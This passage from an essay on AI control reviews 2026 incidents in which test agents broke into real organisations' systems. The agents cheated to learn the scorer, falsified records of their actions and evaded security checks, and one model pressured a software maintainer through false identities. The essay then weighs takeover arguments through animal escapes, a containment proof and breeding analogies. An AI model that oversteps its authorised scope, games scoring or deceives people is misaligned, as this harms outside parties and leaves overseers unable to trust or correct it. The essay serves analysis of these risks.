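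OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, it deliberately switched off the classifiers that detect and block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, where they gained access to private data and repositories.

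The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out their flags by cheating, but assumed the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their flags. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It reports that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought task solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

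#### Applying the four explanations

Faults in the set-up clearly contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

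The agents also misunderstood how they would be scored, but in the samples METR examined, they often recognised that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

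A shortcut is therefore the best overall explanation, and OpenAI found signs that training had encouraged it. During a training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication between agents and complicated forms of cheating both became more frequent, though OpenAI had asked for neither. Training then reinforced the cheating.

The evidence of resistance is weaker. Agents falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, they did this to fool the scorer and rarely thought about hiding anything from people. They often thought about how to get past automated security checks. Correction includes restricting a system, so this counts as resistance in a limited sense, but it falls far short of hindering engineers who are trying to switch the system off.

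Several of the agents also risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which fits badly with a survival drive. This does not prove that they would have accepted retraining, because, as Bostrom argued, software that exists in many copies may lose little when one copy stops.

METR's conclusions have limits. Its investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says any important removals were disclosed. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators.

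#### How people regained control

OpenAI had already interrupted the agents' communication once, in early July, when it investigated an outage and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages agents had left there. Agents in new runs soon found another way to communicate. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that these agents knew about the earlier repair, so this looks more like rediscovery than resistance. In late May, one team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant this was.

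Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some noticed they had lost access and waited. Others turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the runs. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights (its adjustable values). METR did not investigate this last stage, so there is no independent account of whether the agents did anything to avoid being stopped.

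### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had intended the models to attack fictional companies inside a simulation, and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The models had been through safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for its public models.

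The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
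- An internal test model broke into one company's application, later realised that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to operational failures rather than to misaligned models, and says none of the models pursued a goal of its own. A faulty set-up and a misunderstanding explain most of what happened, but they explain Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, it is at least as likely that the model was taking a shortcut. Mythos 5 is a borderline case because its mistaken belief was also what allowed it to carry on.

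Nobody was trying to correct the models at the time, so none of this was resistance to correction. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about the internet connection until the review in late July, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic then stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

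In July 2026 AISI, which tests models for the UK government, ran seven models on two simulated networks to measure their hacking ability. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers, but it did not intend the agents to act against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

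In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

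Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty set-up cannot explain everything. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid targeting people. Because AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real, it is hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood or took a shortcut. Repeating the runs after telling the agent plainly that everyone outside the simulated network was real would help to distinguish the two.

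Mythos 5 hid its behaviour from an outsider who stood in the way of its task, which is some evidence that it might also hide its behaviour from a supervisor. However, no agent tried to break out of AISI's isolated test environment or attack its systems. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was one of two testing organisations to disclose such cases on 4 August, and some of the attempts they reported succeeded.

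### A shelved model and a low risk rating

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That description could fit any of the four explanations, and it is unclear from the report which safeguards were on during the tests. OpenAI did keep control in the most relevant sense, because it found the problem and withheld the model.

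The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. The card rates the risk from misalignment as low, which is the developer's own judgement of a product it sells. This rating is compatible with the incidents in July, because a model might go beyond its instructions in tests without the usual safeguards and still pose little risk in ordinary use. But Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of those incidents, and a developer's rating can only reflect behaviour the developer has noticed.

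### Which premises the cases support

The 2026 cases are strong evidence that AI systems can behave in ways their developers did not intend. The objection that a more careful developer would have avoided these problems has some support, since Anthropic and AISI both admit that better monitoring would have helped, and OpenAI overlooked a warning in May. But carelessness explains why the agents could reach real systems better than it explains why so many used that access when they knew it was out of scope. OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during training is the best support here for premise 1, though a habit of taking shortcuts does not amount to a steady aim of the system's own.

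The Hugging Face case also supports premise 2. OpenAI gave its agents separate tasks, but they organised themselves into a group of hundreds. The group achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have. The investigators struggled to understand the records even with AI's help.

Support for premise 3 is much weaker. A proper test would involve announcing a correction that conflicts with what a system is pursuing, clearly telling the system to accept it, and seeing whether it does. Of the experiments and incidents here, the shutdown experiments come closest, and the three models that the DeepMind team tested complied once their instructions were clear enough. Nobody reports a comparable test of the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

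People stopped the activity or shut the agents out once they understood what was happening. This is little evidence for or against premise 4, because the agents were mostly not trying to avoid being stopped. Detecting the activity took longer than stopping it. AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before the alert, and OpenAI's had been attacking Hugging Face for two days before being shut out.

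## Caged and tamed animals

The incidents of 2026 hardly tested premise 4, the claim that a capable enough system that resists correction will succeed. So people often argue about it by analogy with animals, which humans have controlled for thousands of years with mixed success.

A cage limits what an animal can do but doesn't change its inclinations, so a caged tiger is as dangerous as a wild one to anyone who enters the cage. Taming makes an individual animal tolerate people, usually because someone has handled it since it was very young. Its offspring don't inherit this tolerance, so a tame tiger's cubs are born as wild as any others. Domestication changes a whole population over generations, because people control which animals breed.

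Methods for controlling AI can be divided in a similar way. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises Bostrom's distinction between capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it aims that suit people. A cage is a form of capability control. Training a model to be helpful is more like taming, but only loosely, because a tamer must work with the animal's existing instincts.

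### Tigers, gorillas and owls

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In a 2025 interview with CBS he compared humanity to somebody who has a "really cute tiger cub". According to Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he added that the owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it has grown up. The argument has three premises:

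1. The cub is safe to live with now only because it is small and weak.
2. It will grow strong enough to kill its owner.
3. The owner cannot be sure that it will not want to.

The owner therefore has reason to worry before the cub has done anything wrong. The comparison is an argument for caution rather than a forecast. In the same interview, Hinton put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% but called that a "wild guess".

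A grown tiger can kill its owner even though it is much less intelligent. If the comparison with AI holds, an AI system could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, as long as it was powerful in some other way. But people can also hold tigers securely for years because tigers are less intelligent, and tigers have no prospect of taking control from their keepers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that the survival of tigers now depends entirely on humans.

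*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Russell's description of the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible*. He writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". The argument assumes that gorillas lost control of their future because humans became more intelligent than they are, and that we would stand in the same relation to machines far more intelligent than us. If both assumptions are true, our future would depend on what the machines did. The argument does not require malice from humans or machines. People cleared much of the gorillas' forest because they wanted the land, and the gorillas' greater strength did not prevent it.

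Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet survive only because we allow it. This is a good reply, because an AI system with uneven abilities could be worse than people at several things and still prevail if it were better at the things that decided the outcome.

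*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) identifies two other weaknesses in the gorilla argument. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring power. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of the process that produces AI systems. The strength of this second point depends on premise 1, because developers start in a far better position than the gorillas' ancestors did only to the extent that training gives systems the aims developers intend.

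Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building nests and decide that life would be easier with an owl to help them. One sparrow asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. Their leader answers that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so taming can wait. Most of the flock flies off to search. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished, with the two or three who stayed behind finding it extremely hard to study taming without an owl to practise on, and fearing that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer.

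This argument is about the order of the work, and it depends on three assumptions: getting an owl is easier than taming one, the flock will do the easier job first, and a grown owl will leave little time to learn taming. If so, the sparrows should work on taming before they fetch an egg, even if owls can be tamed. The best objection to this advice is also in the fable, where the sparrows who stay behind make little progress without an owl to practise on. AI developers are somewhat better off because they can practise on weaker systems, as Chen and colleagues did when their agents reduced ten known alignment failures. Such practice helps if the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones closely enough, and if developers are willing to stop building stronger ones when the practice goes badly.

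It would therefore take a different discovery to answer each argument. Good evidence of how a system will behave once it is more capable would answer Hinton's argument. An explanation of how a less intelligent party could keep control of a more intelligent one would answer Russell's. Developers would answer Bostrom's by solving enough of the control problem before they needed the solution.

### An orangutan with a key

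Enclosures often fail because keepers are wrong about what an animal can do. In Radiolab's *Fu Manchu* (2010), Jerry Stones, who was head keeper at the Henry Doorly Zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, describes finding five orangutans in the elm trees near the elephant building. They had climbed down into the moat around their enclosure, gone through a furnace-room door that staff always kept locked, and walked out through the building. Stones assumed somebody had forgotten to lock the door.

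About a week later the orangutans got out again, and he threatened to fire the next person who left the door open. A few days after that, the keepers watched from behind a hill while a male named Fu Manchu opened the door himself. They found some sticks nearby, guessed that he was using them as tools, and began to search the enclosure every day. Within a week or two the orangutans had escaped again and were back in the trees.

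Stones then noticed something shiny at the corner of Fu Manchu's mouth. It was a piece of wire about four inches long, bent to fit inside his lower lip. He had been using it to pull back the latch.

Stones remembered this as happening in late 1966 or 1967. In *Orangutan Houdini Author's Note*, Neme dates the first of these escapes to October 1968 and admits that some details of her retelling are guesses. She also reports that the orangutan had escaped before, by opening a chain-link fence and twisting off padlocks, and that staff had responded with stronger padlocks and steel plates. Each new precaution dealt with the last escape method the keepers had thought of, whether that was a weak padlock, a careless colleague or a stray stick.

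Whether Fu Manchu meant to deceive anyone is harder to establish. The primatologist Rob Shumaker told Radiolab that the story can't prove he did, though Shumaker has no doubt of it. Fu Manchu may have kept the wire in his mouth because he knew Stones would take it away, or because the mouth is a convenient place for an orangutan to carry things.

In 1985, an orangutan named Ken Allen twice got out of a new enclosure at San Diego Zoo and baffled his keepers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist*, a keeper dressed as a visitor and hid behind some rocks. He saw Ken Allen press his hands against one wall of the moat and his feet against the other, and inch his way up. The disguise was sensible because an animal may behave differently when it knows its keepers are watching. An AI system may also behave differently if it can tell when people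 are testing it.

The keepers in Omaha were more intelligent than Fu Manchu by any general measure, but he escaped because they misjudged one of his skills. A system may therefore be able to defeat a particular safeguard without being more capable than people overall. By Neme's account, though, Fu Manchu typically just sat by the building after an escape and waited for his keepers, and he never hurt anyone. Stones could be wrong several times because each mistake left him with little more to do than climb a tree. Developers can learn from a system's escapes in the same way if the escapes are equally harmless and somebody notices them. Fu Manchu was easy to spot in an elm tree, but Anthropic at first missed its models' intrusions altogether.

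### A chimpanzee in the family

Travis the chimpanzee lived mostly outside a cage, and his owners relied on taming to control him. Sandra and Jerome Herold of Stamford, Connecticut, bought him when he was three days old and raised him at home. He ate at the table, dressed himself, opened doors with keys, and wore a seat belt in their tow truck. In February 2009, when he was 13, he took Sandra's car keys and left the house. Her friend Charla Nash, whom Travis knew, came to help get him back inside, holding one of his favourite toys. Travis attacked her, leaving her blind and severely disfigured, and a police officer shot him dead.

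There had been warnings before the 2009 attack. In 2003 Travis got out of the Herolds' car and was loose for several hours at a busy junction. Connecticut then passed a law against keeping large primates as pets, but officials did not enforce it against the Herolds because they had owned Travis for so long and he did not seem to be a danger to the public. After the attack, two people claimed that he had bitten them in the 1990s, though the defence in Nash's lawsuit denied one of these bites.

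Even 13 years without a serious attack is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an attack was the same every year, it could have been as high as 21% a year and still be consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance also probably varied from year to year. Joe Martin, an orangutan who acted in silent films, began to attack people when he reached adolescence, and in 1924 Universal Pictures decided he was too dangerous to work with and sold him to a circus. Owners can infer little about an ape's adult behavior from a gentle childhood, as Hinton assumes in his tiger argument.

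Training an AI system can leave a similar gap. The models that Dubiński and colleagues tested behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a question contained certain cues. The toy, Nash's new hairstyle, her unfamiliar car, or the sedative Sandra had put in his tea may have triggered Travis's attack, but nobody knows which of them mattered, if any did. Developers have an advantage because they can rerun the same model, changing one cue at a time.

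Travis's attack gives premise 4 little support. He may have been resisting Nash's attempt to get him indoors, but he may also have been frightened or confused. In either case, one armed officer ended the attack within minutes of arriving, which shows that a tame animal can do terrible harm to the people around it and still be well within society's power to stop.

### The working elephant

The Herolds let Travis live among people because they wanted his company, while other owners let animals out to work. A logging elephant has to leave its pen to haul timber, and its handler can't restrain an animal weighing several tonnes by force, so safety outside the pen depends mainly on taming.

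A circus elephant has to leave its enclosure to perform, so a strong pen can't protect people if its taming fails during a show. In August 1994, an elephant named Tyke killed her trainer during a circus performance in Honolulu, then ran through the streets for more than half an hour before police shot her.

An AI system also needs some access to the world to be useful. An agent can't repair a company's servers without permission to change them, and that permission also lets it break them. Alfonseca and colleagues argue more generally that completely isolating a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than the most gifted people, might mean giving up its enormous potential benefits.

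Developers can also choose something between full confinement and unrestricted access, just as an elephant can work in a forest far from any crowd. Many useful tasks need only narrow access. But companies earn more from agents that can do more, so they have a reason to keep widening access. As they do, safety depends more on what training has done to the system.

### When the captive is the more intelligent one

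Fu Manchu, Travis and Tyke all had keepers more intelligent than they were. Hinton expects AI developers to lose that advantage. In August 2025 he dismissed the idea that people could remain dominant over "submissive" AI systems, because systems much smarter than us would have many ways to get around human control. Egan (2025) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton thought such systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

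Hinton returned to the subject in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he did not believe people could keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape". He expected smarter systems to have more complex intentions and to be better at escaping. He also pointed out that a cyberattacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time.

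A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. But that calculation assumes the attacker can keep trying after each failure. If people notice the first failed attempt and shut the system down, the system gets only one attempt, with a 0.1% chance of success. The orangutan Fu Manchu could try repeatedly because his keepers kept returning him to the same enclosure.

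Hinton was rejecting only one way of keeping control. Egan reports that Hinton thinks people may still be able to make AI systems care about them, as a mother cares for her baby, because "we're still in control". People also don't always have to outthink something to stop it. Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, though Russell says Turing didn't put much faith in the idea. Russell expects a superintelligent machine to have prepared for that, and writes that we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat AlphaGo, a champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares.

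That comparison needs some care, because AlphaGo is very easy to switch off. It can outplay anyone at Go, but that skill doesn't help it keep itself running. Russell's reply works only for a system that is good at predicting what people will do and acting before they do it. The reply also relies on premise 3, since the system needs a reason to resist being switched off.

Other speakers at the 2026 conference disagreed with Hinton's emphasis. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked for "science, not science fiction", and that Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, accused people of using such warnings to stop others from releasing free software. Ng may be right about some people's motives, but those motives don't determine whether the warning is true. Hinton conceded that nobody really has any idea what AI will be like in ten years.

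In November 2026 Hinton passed on a more urgent warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. Both figures are personal estimates.

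### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They first circulated their paper in 2016 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Turing analysed in the 1930s. Some computer programs eventually halt, and others run for ever. The problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input.

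No procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program would halt if it read its own text. Suppose one could. We could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and applies the procedure to it. Contrary runs forever if the answer is that the program would halt, and halts if the answer is that it wouldn't. When Contrary reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure's answer says it will do, so the procedure is wrong about Contrary.

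Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T halts, does something harmful.
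3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input is the state of the world. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They argue that such a strategy would need the impossible procedure, and conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

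#### Why a particular system might still be containable

The proof that Harm cannot exist is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that works for *every* program. People can still show that a particular program is harmless. For example, they can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never do anything else.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment would be, but the example also shows how much people can do in particular cases. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before halting, among halting programs with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. The record holder with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians did not know whether about 40 programs with five states ever halt.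 In 2024 an online collaboration settled the whole five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

The definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because it requires a guard that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one. A guard that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can block any action it can't show to be safe. Similarly, a zoo doesn't need to predict what its tiger would do in the street, because the wall keeps the tiger inside regardless. Such a guard would make the system less useful, as the pen does with the elephant. The proof doesn't address how much usefulness a developer would lose, which is a practical question.

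The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. HaltHarm could be a very stupid program, and the theorem applies as much to phone apps as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we can't prove an app won't set off a nuclear war, yet we use our phones with confidence. They doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. They also argue that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program behaves as required, works only for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. These are reasonable worries about complicated, adaptable systems, but they don't follow from the theorem. The theorem does mean that developers can't build one AI checker that gives a correct verdict on every other AI system.

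### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI can't be fully controlled is broader than the containment proof because it covers every kind of control, not only checking programs for harm. In *On Controllability of AI*, he notes that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable even in principle, and he concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI". He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for it would also work for easier cases.

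Even if no method could control a self-improving superintelligence, some method might still control the systems that companies build next year, just as a lock that the world's best burglar can pick may still keep out nearly everyone else. Yampolskiy describes a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses as fully controllable, and he thinks some types of control are probably possible in some situations. The lack of a proof that control is possible is only weak evidence that it's impossible, since engineers regularly build things before anyone has proved that they can.

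Yampolskiy agrees with Yudkowsky that people should study the problem closely before giving up on it. But he sets a very high standard for success because he holds that safety cannot be partial when humanity's survival is at stake. By that standard, a system with a 10% chance of escaping control and one with a 0.1% chance are both failures, though the difference would matter a great deal to anyone who had to live with one of them.

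## Domesticated animals

Unlike a tame tiger's cubs, most puppies take easily to people, because for thousands of years people have decided which dogs breed. In a talk called *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry argues optimistically that, just as people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, developers might shape AI systems by selecting for helpfulness and against aggression.

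If the comparison holds, a powerful system would not try to escape its developers, so they would not need to outthink it. Whether it holds depends on how closely AI training resembles breeding, and on which aspects of breeding made dogs docile.

### What counts as domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and so decide which genes reach the next generation. Domestication in this sense comes in degrees. Most house cats, for example, choose their own mates, so they are incompletely domesticated at best. Today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by the same test, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and competing with other models.

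In 2025, two groups of biologists, one led by Robert Spengler and the other by Kathryn Lord, published rival definitions of domestication. Both rejected definitions based on human control or usefulness to people. Lord's group treats domestication as an evolutionary process that results from the interaction between humans and another species, and considers a population domestic only if it can't sustain itself away from human surroundings. Horses can, so under this definition they are not domestic. Spengler and Oliveira (2026, *Response to: Towards a universal definition of ‘domestication’*) find this scheme too complicated and some of its results odd, such as counting bedbugs as domestic but not body lice. They also accept a critic's point that their own group's definition largely removes the distinction between domesticated species and wild ones that live alongside people.

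The optimistic comparison is about what people can achieve by choosing which animals breed, so it needs the definition that Boudry and Friederich use. The broader definitions may well be better for archaeologists, but if a bedbug can be domesticated, calling an animal domesticated doesn't imply that people are in charge.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders can use the formula R = h²S to predict how much the average of a trait in a population will change in one generation. The response, R, is that change. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences which parents pass on. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population.

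Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness and the average is 2.0. She breeds only from the tamest, whose average is 5.0, so S is 3.0. If heritability is 0.35, then R = 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.05, and the next generation will average 3.05. The cubs do not inherit the parents' other 1.95 points of advantage, which came from things like gentle handling. If handling explained all the differences between the foxes, heritability would be zero and the cubs would average 2.0 however tame their parents were, so the parents would be tamed but the population would not become domesticated.

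Selecting for tameness can also change traits that the breeder ignores, such as the shape of the ears. Heritability is the inherited variance in tameness divided by the total variance in tameness. To predict the change in ear shape, we replace the inherited variance in this ratio with the inherited *covariance* of tameness and ear shape, which measures how far the same genes affect both. Suppose the total variance in tameness is 4, the covariance is 0.4, and the selected parents are on average 3.0 points tamer than the population. The average ear score will then change by 0.4 ÷ 4 × 3.0 = 0.3 points per generation.

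### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to domesticate the silver fox, a dark variety of the red fox, at a research institute in Novosibirsk. His team started with farm foxes, most of which reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, though a few were more curious. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the team first removed fearful and aggressive animals from the breeding stock and then selected for friendliness. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the team bred from roughly the tamest 10% of each generation.

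Dogs and wolves differ in how they live as well as in their genes, so comparing them cannot show what selection did. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* gives this as the reason for studying foxes, which researchers can keep under the same conditions. The institute kept farm foxes that it did not select for behaviour and bred a separate line for aggression.

The selected foxes became tamer quickly. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and continued it after his death, reported in 1999 that the tamest class, foxes eager for human contact, made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By the time she wrote, it made up 70–80% of the selected population.

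*The domestication of the larynx* recounts that within six generations the team also saw tail wagging, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, none of which it had selected for. Some foxes had shorter legs and snouts, mating was no longer strictly seasonal, and stress hormone levels fell. These changes resemble what biologists call the domestication syndrome, a group of traits that many domesticated mammals are supposed to share.

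#### Where the foxes came from

The foxes that Belyaev started with descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes for decades, according to Lord and colleagues (2020). Popular accounts often say that he started with wild foxes, as does *Evolution of the sheep coat*. According to *Fear and Foxes*, breeders on Prince Edward Island had favoured animals that had beautiful fur and would reproduce in captivity, and their foxes contributed to the Russian fur industry. Sources disagree about how much of this earlier selection was for behaviour. *Human Social Evolution* mentions about 50 years of captive breeding, while *Being a Dog* claims more than 50 generations of selection for docility. On either account, some of the changes credited to Belyaev may be older than his experiment.

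A 2021 study of skulls supports the objection. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that wild foxes differed more from both selected and unselected farm foxes than the two farm groups differed from each other. The samples were small, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary. The syndrome is also in some doubt. *The taming of the neural crest* reports that most domesticated mammals show only part of it, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause.

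The main result about behaviour still holds, because the unselected farm foxes had similar ancestry and did not become eager for human company. The claim that selecting for tameness alone produced the floppy ears and short snouts looks weaker. An experiment that began with wild-caught rats supports that claim a little, since selecting for tameness again produced changes that weren't selected for, though the reported ones were in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry.

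The foxes responded to selection so fast in the first ten generations that the genetic variation for tameness must largely have been there already. Belyaev's team made an existing tendency common. If Marks and colleagues are right about language models, post-training does something similar by strengthening one of the many characters a model learned to simulate in pretraining. Both cases suggest that selection for docility can work quickly when the tendency already exists, but a model also learns to simulate villains in pretraining.

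### From breeding to training

Developers select among a model's behaviours during training, and among the trained models afterwards.

| | Breeding dogs | Training one model | Choosing between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The puppies in a generation | The model's answers to a task | Versions that differ in data, method or design |
| Who selects | The breeder | A person, program or other model that scores the answers | The developer, then customers |
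| What is inherited | The genes of the chosen parents | The adjusted numerical values | Data, methods and sometimes the values themselves |

The middle column is the least like breeding, because one model changes repeatedly rather than a population, and each change carries over to the next step. Improvements that a system learns can also pass directly to its successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit characteristics that a parent acquired during its life. A dog that has learned to herd sheep cannot pass the skill to its puppies through inheritance.

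Some AI methods are almost literally a form of breeding. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on sets of programming problems. An agent's score largely determines whether it has "offspring". Boudry counts this as domestication because people chose the tests. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "breeder scenario" for any arrangement in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction.

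Heritability has no exact counterpart in training, because training writes each improvement into the model. The closest equivalent is how far a good score reflects a disposition that will persist in new situations. Some models that Dubiński and colleagues treated for misalignment did well on standard questions but much worse on slightly different ones, so part of the improvement did not carry over.

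### Breeding or natural evolution?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that evolution selected our ancestors purely for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. A process can therefore produce a capable mind that doesn't care about what the process selected for, and they expect training to do the same.

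Selective breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is in at least one respect. A breeder chooses the trait to favour and much of the environment, while nobody chose either for our ancestors. Developers likewise choose the text, tasks and scoring. Dogs also evolved around people, and we judge them by how they behave around people. Like humans, they don't single-mindedly maximise their descendants, but this doesn't matter to their owners.

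Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numerical parameters, is also more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and then accept the rest of the animal's genes with it. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the model's score. A language model can also already describe in some detail what its developers want, whereas a dog's genome contains no concept of a good companion. Training might connect the model's concept of what developers want to its behaviour, although a model can have an accurate concept of a good assistant and still portray a bad one.

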